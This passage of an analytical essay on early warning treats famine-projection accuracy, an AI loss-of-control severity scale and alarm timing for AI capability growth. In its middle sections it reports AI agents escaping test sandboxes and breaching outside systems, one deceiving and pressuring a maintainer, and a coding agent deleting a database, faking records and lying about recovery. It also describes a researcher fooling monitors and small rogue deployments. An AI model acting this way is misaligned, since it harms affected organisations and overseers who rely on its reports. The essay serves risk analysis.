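| Cautious analyst | 76 of 76 | 2 of 24 | 78% |
| Alert analyst | 64 of 76 | 14 of 24 | 78% |

The alert analyst catches seven times as many changes as the cautious one but raises 12 false alarms. Both score 78%, so the score doesn't reflect this difference, which would matter a great deal to an aid agency paying for either analyst's work.

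*How accurate is food security early warning?* (Choularton and Krishnamurthy, 2019) assessed FEWS NET's accuracy in Ethiopia from 2011 to mid-2017. Accuracy was high overall but mixed where areas moved from food security into crisis. It was lower in the north-east, where food is generally scarcer, and fell significantly during the 2015–16 El Niño, whose effects varied across the country.

### Why calm areas raise the score

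Accuracy also varies widely between countries. Bertetti and colleagues found it was about 92% in Uganda and Cameroon, 60% in South Sudan and 57% in Somalia. Uganda is in Phase 1 most of the time, so an analyst could usually be right there by always projecting Phase 1.

The differences could arise even if analysts everywhere were equally skilled. If they were all right about 92% of areas in Phase 1 or 2 and 48% of areas in worse phases, they would score 88% in a country where 90% of areas were in Phase 1 or 2, but 61% in a country where only 30% were. An average across a continent also depends on the share of areas in Phase 1 or 2, so the 84% gives little idea of how far to trust a projection of Phase 4.

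A newer study looks more closely at the hard cases. Seyffer, Schauss and colleagues (2026), in *Food Insecurity Projections for Anticipatory Action*, compared FEWS NET's projections for Somalia with those of the IPC's own working groups from 2017 to 2025:

| | FEWS NET | IPC |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 61.8% | 64.5% |
| Too severe | 26.6% | 22.0% |
| Not severe enough | 11.6% | 13.6% |

For Phases 3 and 4, both were right less than half the time. These phases matter most to aid schemes that release money when a projection crosses a set level. Projections of Phase 4 were followed by a milder phase more often than by Phase 4.

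Part of this pattern comes from the scale itself. A Phase 4 projection can be too mild only if famine follows, which is rare, so nearly all errors in these projections will be overestimates. But the scale can't explain why FEWS NET overestimated more than twice as often as it underestimated across all phases. Seyffer and colleagues attribute this to caution, since people may die if a crisis is missed. New kinds of shock may also contribute. Bertetti and colleagues found that accuracy fell most in the projections from summer 2020, when analysts overestimated how much Covid-19 would worsen hunger in places such as Yemen and Sudan.

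Aid complicates the scoring further. FEWS NET's projections already allow for likely aid, but a warning may bring in more. The crisis then turns out milder than projected, and the evaluator records an error. Hope Michelson, an economist who has studied the IPC, says its warnings are always wrong if they are correct and effective.

The Somali comparison also shows that two organisations can use the same scale differently. FEWS NET and the IPC graded current conditions almost identically, with average phases of 2.26 and 2.28. But in some districts, FEWS NET projected Phase 4 or 5 in 20% to 30% of months and the IPC in no more than 10%. Some of the gap may come from timing, because FEWS NET was projecting four to eight months ahead and the IPC mostly two to five. An agency that switched from FEWS NET to the IPC would see fewer alarms even if conditions in Somalia had not improved. Some agencies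 faced this switch when cuts in American funding temporarily shut FEWS NET down.

### Estimates that stop just short of the line

All these studies treat the later assessment as correct. In 2021, the IPC invited outside researchers to check the assessments themselves. Erin Lentz, Michelson, Kathy Baylis and Chungmann Kim published the main results in *Nature Food* in 2025. They examined nearly 10,000 assessments from 2017 to 2023, covering 917 million people in 33 countries.

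The test depends on the 20% line between Phases 2 and 3. Hunger doesn't change abruptly at 20%, so roughly as many areas should have 19% of people in crisis as have 21%. If analysts move doubtful cases to one side of the line, there will be too many areas just on that side and too few just on the other. The test showed clear bunching just below the line, in countries with quite different levels of hunger. The University of Illinois paper *Global measures consistently underestimate food insecurity* reports that analysts were more likely to place an area just under the line when their data conflicted.

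Using the same data as the analysts, the researchers estimated that 293.1 million people were in Phase 3 or worse. The IPC had counted 226.9 million, so the official figures may have missed more than one person in five. The researchers' total is less certain than the bunching because it depends on how they combined measures of hunger that often give different results.

Analysts tend to err toward lower grades, even though a higher grade can bring money. Baylis thinks this is because they fear being accused of exaggeration. In about 20 interviews, people at agencies that use the IPC did tend to assume that it overstates crises.

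The bunching casts some doubt on the evidence that projections are too severe. Suppose that the IPC projects Phase 3, that 22% of people really are in crisis, and that the analysts later settle on 19%. An evaluator would record an overestimate, although the projection was right. This could account for some of the IPC's apparent errors in Somalia, and for some of FEWS NET's if its analysts are similarly reluctant. Nobody can tell how many without a measure of hunger independent of the same analysts.

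### When nobody can count the dead

In a war, analysts may lack the data to tell whether a threshold has been crossed. *Rethinking current famine classification*, by de Zwarte, de Waal and Lumey, reports that about 95% of Gaza's population was in Phase 3 or worse from December 2023 to October 2025. Yet the IPC's Famine Review Committee did not find famine in Gaza Governorate until 22 August 2025, because it lacked robust data on deaths.

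The IPC allows for some missing data. FEWS NET (2024) describes a "Famine Likely" label for areas with too little data for a full classification, and the "reasonable evidence" rule requires clear evidence on only two tests. But analysts still need some evidence on the third test, and a warring party may control who can collect it. De Zwarte and colleagues argue that authorities have a reason to restrict access as long as anything short of Phase 5 counts as "not famine".

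They have two further objections to the death-rate test. The first is that a single threshold, though easy to apply everywhere, represents a much larger collapse in a healthy population than in one where many people were already dying young. Before the war, fewer than 0.1 people per 10,000 died each day in Gaza, so deaths had to rise more than twentyfold to reach the threshold. In rural Somalia or South Sudan, a six- or sevenfold rise would be enough. The second objection is that deaths rise late. In the occupied Netherlands in 1944, rations fell below subsistence level three months before mortality increased.

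Parts of Sudan may now be in that interval. In October 2026, the International Rescue Committee's *War and El Niño-driven drought deplete food stocks* reported that child malnutrition in two South Darfur camps was already above the famine threshold, while child deaths had reached "emergency levels". The World Bank also warned in 2026 that the data behind food-security projections were eroding, just as monitors had recorded simultaneous famines in Gaza and Sudan.

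### A scale for loss of control

The Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, has proposed a severity scale for loss of control, the state in which people can no longer prevent, constrain or reverse what an AI system does. Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Risk*, adapted it from the "indications and warning" method that American intelligence agencies developed in the Cold War to anticipate attacks. They list seven indicators:

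- scheming, such as planning to evade oversight while appearing aligned
- manipulation, such as exploiting vulnerable users or weak oversight
- deception, the systematic creation of false beliefs
- self-preservation, which includes resisting shutdown or correction
- unauthorised resource acquisition, such as gaining access to networks or data beyond set limits
- goal misgeneralisation, the competent pursuit of an aim that looked right in training but is wrong in a new situation
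- drift, a gradual loss of alignment during use

These are kinds of behaviour to look for, with no unit of measurement. The institute calls a documented case of one an "indication". The number, setting and seriousness of such cases determine the level, from 0 to 5. In condensed form, keeping the original semicolons and "and/or":

| Level | Conditions |
|---|---|
| 0 Baseline | No indications anywhere |
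| 1 Low | Indications only in research or controlled evaluations |
| 2 Medium | Several research findings converging on the same indicator, or isolated production incidents; and/or behaviour in real use that remains sporadic |
| 3 High | Multiple production incidents with consistent patterns; two or more indicators in the same system or context; and/or indicators becoming more frequent, sophisticated or coordinated |
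| 4 Severe | Widespread production incidents; three or more indicators in a single case; evidence of strategic concealment; measurable harm; and/or systems able to operate outside intended limits while actively undermining safety mechanisms |
| 5 Emergency | Control fundamentally compromised, corrective measures ineffective and harm at scale; and/or autonomous pursuit of misaligned objectives with cascading effects |

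"Production" means real use, as opposed to a test. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues took no position in February on which level the world had reached.

### The incidents of summer 2026

Six months later, the Institute for Security and Technology applied the scale to three sets of incidents. All began in tests of the models' hacking skills and involved AI agents acting on real outside systems without authorisation.

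In July, Hugging Face disclosed that an autonomous agent had been operating inside its infrastructure. Hugging Face and OpenAI then traced the intrusion to two OpenAI models, one of them unreleased. The models had left an isolated test environment while working on a security challenge. Hugging Face reconstructed about 17,600 actions over four and a half days. The institute identified two indicators, unauthorised resource acquisition and goal misgeneralisation.

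Anthropic then reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs. In six of them, Claude models had reached the internet from an outside partner's test environment and breached three organisations' production systems. The models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but someone had left a live connection by mistake. In one run, the model reasoned that its plan would be a real attack on the real internet, then concluded that the setting was staged and went ahead. The institute again identified unauthorised resource acquisition.

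The UK AI Security Institute reported its own cases on 4 August. It had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the filters that companies use to prevent misuse. A Claude Mythos 5 agent took 15 of the 17 unsanctioned actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the most serious case, a Claude agent tried to get malicious code into an open-source project and deceived and pressured its maintainer, who refused. The AI Security Institute found no evidence of resulting harm. The Institute for Security and Technology named three indicators for this case: unauthorised resource acquisition, deception and manipulation.

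### Was it Level 2?

The institute rated the incidents Level 2 on 6 August, when members of Congress were already asking OpenAI for answers. Its reasons were that the behaviour had moved beyond test environments into production systems and that all the cases involved the same indicator, unauthorised resource acquisition.

The scheme's wording could justify a much higher grade for the British case. One of the conditions for Level 4 is that three or more indicators converge in a single case, and the institute named three in this one. If meeting any one condition is enough, the case belongs at Level 4.

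Level 4 can also be read as requiring all of its first four conditions, because "and/or" appears only after the fourth. The British case would then not qualify, since such incidents were not widespread and the maintainer had prevented any known harm. An example in the February report supports this reading. In 2025, a coding agent deleted a company's live database, created more than 4,000 fake user records to hide the loss and falsely claimed that nobody could restore the data. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues linked the behaviour to three indicators (deception, self-preservation and scheming) but described the event as isolated and quickly contained, so they can hardly have meant such an event to rank one step below an emergency.

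Even the stricter reading doesn't lower the rating to Level 2. Level 3 has a separate condition for two or more indicators in the same system or context, and meeting one condition seems to be enough. The British case had three indicators and the Hugging Face case had two. OpenAI also disclosed that earlier models had met the same obstacle in the test environment and given up, which fits the Level 3 condition about growing sophistication. In its August analysis, the institute doesn't explain why Level 3 does not apply.

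Level 2 makes the most sense as an overall judgement. The incidents happened in tests with some safeguards off and no live monitoring, and at Anthropic they affected about one run in 23,500. They fit the Level 2 phrase "infrequent edge cases or context-specific anomalies" fairly well. Readers who think "severe" should be reserved for severe cases may prefer this grade to the one a literal reading gives.

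The grade therefore depends on an unwritten rule for applying the text:

| Rule | Deleted database, 2025 | British test case, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any single condition is enough | Level 4 | Level 4 |
| Level 4's first four conditions must hold together, but one Level 3 condition is enough | At least Level 3 | At least Level 3 |
| Choose the best overall description | Probably Level 2 | Probably Level 2 |

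The grade changes by up to two levels depending on the rule, but under any one rule the events all get the same grade. Whichever rule the institute had in mind, a single case from 2025 had already reached the same level, so the August rating is no evidence that the danger had grown.

The second row includes "at least" because the incident might meet the last condition under Level 4, which covers systems that operate outside intended limits while undermining safety mechanisms. The OpenAI models left their test environment and kept going for days. The scheme does not specify whether that counts as "actively undermining" a safety mechanism or only as getting past an obstacle to finish a task.

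The wording also varies. The February report's summary omits the Level 3 condition about two indicators, so a minister who read only the summary would find the Level 2 rating easier to accept than one who read the full table. In August, the institute described Level 2 as requiring both a move into production and convergence on one indicator, whereas in the original, either isolated production incidents or converging research findings were enough.

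### What numerical thresholds add

The IPC also combines several kinds of evidence in one grade and leaves a lot to analysts' judgement, but its rule for combining the evidence is explicit. Famine requires all three tests, with a stated exception when data on one are weak. Where Phases 3 and 4 offer alternatives, the guide joins them with "or". Two analysts may still disagree about how many people are starving in a district, but they should agree on which grade a given number would imply.

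Numbers also make bias easier to detect. Lentz and her colleagues could find the missing areas above the 20% line because analysts had recorded a percentage for each area. If analysts had chosen only between "stressed" and "crisis", nobody could have detected the same reluctance from their ratings. Nobody can check whether the institute's Level 2 rating reflects a similar reluctance to sound alarmist. The institute did complain that some commentary on the incidents was very alarmist and some played them down, so it was aware of pressure from both sides.

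A numerical scale for loss of control could define "widespread" as a set number of incidents per million agent tasks, but only the companies could supply the counts. Anthropic found its six runs only because it searched its own records. A company that never searched would report none, which would help keep the level low. Companies would therefore have an incentive not to search, much like a government's incentive to keep surveyors out of a starving region. Any threshold based on incidents would have to come with a duty to look for them, and a company that had not looked should count as "unknown" instead of Level 0.

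The institute could fix the ambiguity much sooner by stating how many conditions a level requires and by grading the spread of incidents, the number of indicators and the harm separately. The British case had many indicators but little spread or harm. The institute could then give the same case files to several graders working independently. The Loss of Control Observatory's researchers ran a similar check with two experts. If the grades for the British case ranged from Level 2 to Level 4, the institute would need to rewrite the text before anyone attached a response to it.

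## How much time a warning gives

A severity grade helps only if it arrives early enough for someone to respond. What counts is the time left over once the response is complete:

useful warning time = lead time − response time

Suppose moving food to a remote district takes five months. A famine projection made eight months ahead leaves three months to spare. One made four months ahead is a month too late for food, even if it is more accurate, but may still leave time to send cash.

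### What a longer horizon costs

Forecasters of political crises offer lead times of years, while famine analysts offer months. The percentages below are comparable only within each pair:

| System | Looks ahead | Share right |
|---|---|---|
| Task force's state-failure model | 2 years | about 81% |
| Same model, using older data | 4 years | 75% |
| IPC hunger projections for Somalia | mostly 2–5 months | 64.5% |
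| FEWS NET hunger projections for Somalia | 4–8 months | 61.8% |

Conflict forecasts range from one month ahead, in Mueller and Rauh's model, to 36 months in VIEWS.

Accuracy falls as the horizon lengthens in both pairs, but surprisingly little. Guessing would score 50% on the task force's measure, so doubling the horizon reduced the model's advantage over guessing by about a fifth. The drop was larger for Baillie and colleagues, whose two-year model did only about half as well as their one-year model, relative to random ranking.

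The task force's indicators change so slowly that they look nearly the same four years before a crisis as two years before it, which makes its small loss of accuracy at the longer range less impressive. About 7% of the country-years in its riskiest fifth had a crisis, so a country that stayed in that group would wait an average of 14 years for one. A "two years' warning" is therefore closer to a warning of a crisis some time in the next decade or two.

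News coverage has the opposite weakness, because it leaves only weeks to act. In countries long at peace, it shifts in the month before fighting breaks out, which makes it a good guide to timing. A government can use both kinds of indicator for different responses. It can train mediators during years of high structural risk, which does no harm if war never comes, and send them when news coverage suddenly changes.

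With AI, capability is the slow indicator, but it changes far faster than infant mortality.

### METR's time horizon

The best-known measure of that speed is the time horizon published by METR, the AI evaluator. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines it as the length of task that an AI agent should complete with a given reliability, where length means the time a human expert needs. The tasks come from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR pays skilled people to do most of them and averages the successful times. The AI agent then attempts each task six times, and METR fits a curve that can be written as

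probability of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^b)

In this formula, t is the time the task takes a human, b controls how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the 50% time horizon, since the formula gives one half when t equals h. If b were 1, the horizon at 80% reliability would be a quarter of h, and at 99% about a hundredth. A danger that requires long, nearly faultless work could therefore arrive well after the 50% horizon reaches the length of that work.

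GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of roughly that length, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A two-hour horizon therefore doesn't mean that an AI has an even chance on every two-hour task. It also doesn't mean that the AI works for two hours.

The horizon has grown exponentially since 2019. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Greenblatt, 2025) gives a long-run doubling time of about 210 days, with 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. In January, METR (2026) enlarged its set of tasks and calculated that the horizon had doubled every 89 days since 2024, compared with 109 days on the old set. METR published its latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on 20 November. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human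 Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that models such as GPT-6 Astra now complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles every 3.6 months, or about 110 days. The rise from 89 to 110 days isn't good evidence of a slowdown, because METR had changed the tasks again, and the January change alone had moved the figure by almost a fifth.

Any single horizon estimate is much less certain than the trend. In March, METR (2026) had only about 230 tasks, none longer than 30 hours, and its confidence intervals often extended by a factor of two in both directions. It estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. If the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, the two ends of that interval are 13 months of progress apart. METR later warned that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable, and the November update added much longer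 tasks.

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a blogger's reanalysis (ErnestScribbler, 2026), tested how much the trend depends on the estimates of how long tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. But if the human times were systematically wrong by as much as people typically differ from one another, the horizons would change by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. An error that multiplies every horizon by the same number doesn't affect the doubling time. An alarm also depends on the level of the horizons, though, and a factor of 2.3 is equivalent to about four months of progress.

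Multiplying task length by the same factor doesn't always increase difficulty by the same amount. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI models. The tenfold increase from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than the one from 30 minutes to five hours. Outside that range, difficulty rises fairly steadily with the logarithm of the time humans take, so the finding matters more for the history of the trend than for its current pace.

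### Progress at twice the old speed

In November, METR also published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026). METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

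Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR would not be surprised if the true speed-up were nearer 1.3 or 3. It guessed that AI's contribution to the research accounted for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, and was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain it.

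The estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its speed-up, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than competitors' are. Outsiders can't easily choose between these explanations, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying the material could help other developers move faster.

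If the central estimate is right, an alarm that would have given 12 months' notice at the old pace now gives about six. Across METR's range of 1.3 to 3 times the old pace, the notice would be four to nine months.

Assessing the risk also took time. If the length of task that models can complete doubles every 3.6 months, it would grow by about 60% during an eleven-week assessment. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July was low, but thought those models had plausibly already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. METR published the review on 5 November, sixteen weeks after 15 July, which is long enough for task length to double again at that rate.

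### How early the alarm must sound

If a capability doubles every d months, it grows by a factor of 2^(R/d) during a response that takes R months. For the response to finish in time, the alarm must therefore sound at

alarm level = dangerous level × 2^(−R/d)

| Response time | Doubling every 7 months | Every 4 months | Every 3.6 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 74% | 59% | 56% |
| 6 months | 55% | 35% | 31% |
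| 12 months | 30% | 12.5% | 10% |

Suppose, for illustration, that a model becomes dangerous once it can complete tasks that take an expert 400 hours, or ten working weeks. If a response takes 12 months and the length of tasks that models can complete doubles every seven months, the alarm should sound at about 120 hours. If that length doubles every four months, the alarm should sound at 50 hours, which is not far above what the best models can do now.

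An alarm based on the wrong doubling time comes either too late or too early. If a government sets it at 30% and the capability then doubles every four months, the warning comes seven months before the danger, five months too late to have safeguards ready. If it sets the alarm at 12.5% and the doubling time is seven months, the warning comes 21 months ahead. The safeguards are then ready nine months before anyone needs them, and during that time the alarm will look false, much as the early warnings for Tunisia and Cameroon did.

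Early alarms are also more likely to be false in the ordinary sense, because there is more time for something to prevent the danger from arriving. Suppose that each doubling has a 20% chance of being the point where progress stalls for good:

| Alarm level | Doublings still needed | Alarms followed by the danger |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.7 | 68% |
| 12.5% | 3 | 51% |
| 5.4% | 4.2 | 39% |

In the last row, the government also allows for horizons that are too low by a factor of 2.3. It has to divide the 12.5% threshold by 2.3, and then about six alarms in ten are false.

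A faster response would help with all of this. If a government prepared enough to respond in six months instead of twelve, it could raise the threshold from 12.5% to 35% at a four-month doubling time. Precision would rise from 51% to 72% with the same test.

### How much notice people have actually had

Anthropic's experience with biological risk shows how slow a good measurement can be. According to Anthropic (2026), its models now pass most of the biology tests it can run quickly, so it can no longer use those tests to argue that the risk is low, though they can't show that the risk is high either. The company therefore supported an extensive wet-lab trial, in which people handle real biological materials in a laboratory. The results were still ambiguous, partly because such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish.

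METR can measure a time horizon in one or two weeks if all goes well, but the result describes general skill at software tasks. A wet-lab trial measures something much closer to the danger but takes much longer. Its result can still be useful after a newer model comes out, because if the old model gave novices substantial help, the new one probably does too. A reassuring result is harder to use, because it doesn't cover the new model.

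Researchers can at least decide in advance what a result would mean. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* describes a randomised trial by Active Site, which tested how access to language models affected novices' laboratory work. The institute asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict the results and to record how each possible result would change their estimates of biological risk. Recording this in advance could save weeks of argument after the trial, though it doesn't make the trial any faster.

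The Forecasting Research Institute's July 2025 biorisk study, *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, is a more direct check on lead time, because the researchers also asked when AI would reach the capabilities that worried the experts. Most participants did not expect AI to match a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test until after 2030, according to the institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*. When the institute and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, ran the test, OpenAI's o3 already matched such a team as of April 2025. AI could probably also give strong answers to long-form questions about biological threats by then, another of the capabilities that worried the experts.

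A government that had planned around the typical forecast would have expected at least five years to prepare, but by the time it could read the study, it had none left. The forecast was wrong about the indicator but not necessarily about the epidemic, because the virology test covers troubleshooting only on paper.

The participants also considered a much more serious scenario, in which AI enables half of non-experts to synthesise influenza. The median expert put the yearly risk in that scenario at 1.25%, or 0.4% if companies prevented users from bypassing their models' safeguards and the law required sellers of synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders. An AI company might strengthen its safeguards within months. Legislation usually takes longer, so lawmakers would have to start well before anyone could demonstrate the capability.

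Forecasts over much shorter periods have also underestimated AI progress. On 14 January 2026, the researcher Ajeya Cotra predicted that the best time horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours, with an 80th percentile of 40 hours. After Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in February, she called her forecast much too conservative in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026). The time horizon of a working week reported in November is close to her 80th percentile, though METR was using a different set of tasks by then.

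A bigger surprise followed METR's assessment of Anthropic. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) estimate that the use of AI makes progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be, roughly the result of crediting AI with 80% of a 1.9-fold speed-up. Less than three months earlier, the chance of such a speed-up by November was under 4% in even the most aggressive of their models.

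People have also expected faster progress than occurred. Greenblatt had seen fairly compelling arguments that the horizon might reach eight hours by August 2025, but it did not. Errors this large make a forecast date a poor basis for deciding when to start a 12-month response.

### The case for a gradual build-up

Whether any threshold gives enough warning depends on how the danger would develop. Companies greatly scaled up reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and completed several training runs much larger than GPT-4's, yet Greenblatt saw no very large jumps in 2025. People who expect a gradual build-up can argue that, because big investments have produced steady progress, a dangerous ability should appear first in weaker forms that evaluators can measure.

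Practical ability may also lag test scores. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolations of METR's trend with data from inside AI companies. At 80% reliability, the extrapolated task lengths are 33 times those OpenAI observed in its own work and 41 times Google's. If practical ability followed the same path at the same speed, a factor of 33 would mean a delay of about 18 months at the current doubling time. Naam thinks the gap is growing, which would make the delay longer. An alarm tied to benchmarks would then go off well before models could do comparable work in the real world, but it would seem false for many months.

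Misbehaviour has also had visible early stages. For a risk report covering early 2026, METR examined the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), AI agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", in which agents run without human knowledge or permission. But they could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation or kept it going against a determined effort to shut it down. If agents learn to start such deployments before they learn to hide them, people should catch some clumsy early attempts.

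### The case for a sudden or unseen danger

A steady rise in ability can still produce a sudden rise in danger. Suppose that an attack requires 50 steps and fails if any one of them fails. An agent that gets each step right 90% of the time completes the attack about 0.5% of the time. At 99% per step, it succeeds about 60% of the time. An evaluator who tracked the individual steps would see a modest improvement, while one who counted only successful attacks would see almost none and then many. Similarly, a modest improvement in hiding could make a rogue deployment much more dangerous if investigators went from almost certainly finding it to probably missing it.

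Progress may also speed up, because AI now does part of the research that improves AI. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calculates how large this effect must already be if AI has doubled the pace of progress at Anthropic. Progress comes from more training compute and better algorithms. If each used to contribute half and compute keeps growing at the same rate, algorithms must now improve three times as fast to double the overall pace. Cotra allows for a range of two to three times.

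Improving algorithms requires both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. In the simple model Cotra uses, the two matter equally, so progress grows with the square root of labour. Improving algorithms two to three times as fast then takes four to nine times as much effective labour. New ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, which raises her rough estimate to ten times as much. Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about twelve-fold. If better models increase this speed-up further, their successors will arrive sooner, and each warning will give less notice than the one before.

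Under the same formula, doubling the pace of algorithmic progress again would take four times as much labour, or about 40 times the level without AI, if experimental computing power grew no faster than before. METR also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own, although researchers described early signs that this might change soon. The case for a sudden acceleration therefore depends on AI labour growing faster than ideas get harder to find. Lifland and colleagues think it will, and now expect that in 2027 a company will probably have AI researchers so good that it would rather lose all its human researchers than lose the AI ones.

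Outsiders could miss much of this acceleration. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the public models alone are consistent with a single jump, Anthropic's Mythos model, and an otherwise unchanged pace. The acceleration becomes clear only when METR adds unreleased models to the graph. A dashboard that relies on public models therefore lags by however long a company uses a model internally before releasing it.

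In *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), Mowshowitz reports that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano thinks an AI takeover could happen within six to twelve months and has called for a pause. If Christiano is right, no threshold would make a 12-month response fast enough, and only measures that are ready now would help.

### What evidence would tell them apart

A one-off jump shortens the warning time for one danger, while a lasting acceleration shortens it for every later one. In *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), a reader's reanalysis of METR's graph, the Anthropic scores fit a jump at Mythos together with a slope 1.63 times as steep as before. The reader agrees that METR's analysis rules out a jump alone. Scores from the next few models, including unreleased ones, should show whether the steeper slope lasts.

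It is much harder to tell a fast but steady trend from one that keeps accelerating. *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* makes this point about the time-horizon data, and a simple calculation shows why. Suppose the horizon doubles every 3.6 months on a steady path, while on an accelerating path each doubling takes 10% less time than the last:

| Growth from today | Steady path | Accelerating path |
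|---|---|---|
| After 1 year | 10-fold | 14-fold |
| After 2 years | 100-fold | 1,400-fold |

After a year, the gap is still within METR's usual margin of error. After two years it would be obvious, but by then a government that had waited for proof would have seen the horizon grow more than a thousandfold. More direct evidence could come sooner from inside the companies, such as the share of research that AI completes without help and whether a shortage of computing power for experiments is slowing that research. Anthropic largely redacted this kind of evidence.

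How much warning we get of hidden misbehaviour depends mainly on whether models still have to write out their reasoning to do hard tasks. METR found in early 2026 that the most advanced models did, so monitors could read that reasoning. A METR researcher, playing the part of a misbehaving model inside Anthropic, disabled or fooled the existing monitors with modest effort. Monitors that could also read the researcher's notes would have caught the attempt almost immediately. METR concluded that current models would find it very hard to disable or fool the monitors. That may change, since the UK AI Security Institute recently reported that frontier models are becoming harder to oversee. Evaluators can check by testing each new model on hard tasks with its written reasoning switched off. If the scores approach those with reasoning, a clean monitoring result will no longer be good evidence that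 the model is behaving well.

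## Whether decision-makers act on warnings

An accurate warning, even months ahead, prevents nothing unless someone acts on it. Two severe droughts in Somalia, six years apart, make an unusually good comparison because the same warning system covered both. Donors responded late to the first and much earlier to the second.

### Somalia in 2011 and 2017

In August 2010, FEWS NET forecast poor rains in East Africa because of a developing La Niña, a cooling of the Pacific that often brings drought to the region. The Center for Global Development's *USAID Saw It Coming, but Fighting Famine Is Still Not Easy* (2011) quotes the increasingly dire updates that followed. That autumn, according to DW, FEWS NET's public maps showed growing areas in red, the colour for an emergency. In March 2011, FEWS NET and a UN food-analysis unit warned specifically of famine, according to FEWS NET's *When early warning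 is not enough* (2012). The United Nations declared famine in parts of southern Somalia on 20 July, 11 months after the forecast of poor rains and four months after the famine warning.

The famine was already under way by the time of the declarations. FEWS NET reports that acute malnutrition exceeded the famine threshold in 11 of 16 places surveyed, and that death rates exceeded it in five areas. Yet significant international funding came only in July, according to Circle of Blue, a water and environment news organisation. The crisis probably killed about 258,000 people, half of them under five, according to IPS's *Another Somalian Famine* (2017). That is an average of about 13,600 deaths a month over the 19 months from October 2010 to April 2012, though some months were much deadlier than others.

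In January 2017, after more failed rains, FEWS NET warned that famine was possible again. Somalia's president declared a national disaster at the end of February. Donors gave more than $1 billion over the year, much of it in the first half, and the United Nations never declared a famine. *Drought, armed conflict and population mortality in Somalia* (Warsame, Frison and Checchi, 2023) estimates that there were about 45,000 excess deaths in 2017 and 2018.

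| | First drought | Second drought |
|---|---|---|
| Specific famine warning | March 2011 | January 2017 |
| Large-scale funding | From July 2011 | From early 2017 |
| Famine declaration | 20 July 2011 | None |
| Estimated deaths | 258,000 | 45,000 |

Earlier funding doesn't fully explain the lower toll in 2017. In 2011, the Islamist group al-Shabaab controlled most of the south and had banned many aid agencies, and world food prices were close to a record. By 2017, agencies could reach more towns and send cash to people's phones. But the comparison rules out poor warnings as the reason donors were slow in 2011. FEWS NET describes its 2011 warnings as notable for their timeliness, quantity and quality, and nothing suggests that the 2017 warnings were much better.

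### Four explanations for a late response

Researchers have studied ignored warnings mostly in connection with war. Their explanations fall roughly into four groups, and each leads us to expect something different in the records:

| Explanation | What the records should show |
|---|---|
| The warning did not arrive | The people in charge didn't know, and acted soon after they found out |
| They did not believe it | They asked for more evidence and acted once the harm was visible |
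| Other priorities won | They accepted the warning but protected another goal, such as an alliance |
| They had no authority or incentive to act | Those who believed it could only pass it on, or expected to suffer for acting |

A better dashboard could help with the first two problems. It would do little about the others.

In *Analysis, War, and Decision* (1978), the political scientist Richard Betts examined famous intelligence failures such as surprise attacks. He concluded that the most crucial mistakes seldom come from the people who collect information and more often come from the leaders who receive it. Leaders make these mistakes because the evidence is ambiguous, they have little time to think, and they interpret new reports in light of what they already believe. Betts doubted that reorganising intelligence agencies would solve this. For example, a more sensitive warning system would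 also raise more false alarms.

*The Warning-Response Problem and Missed Opportunities in Preventive Diplomacy* (George and Holl, 1997) puts more weight on incentives. Leaders who accept a warning have to decide what to do about it, and the options are often unpleasant, so they have a reason to find the evidence unconvincing. This makes the second explanation hard to separate from the last two, since an official who asks for more data may be unsure or may be trying to avoid the decision.

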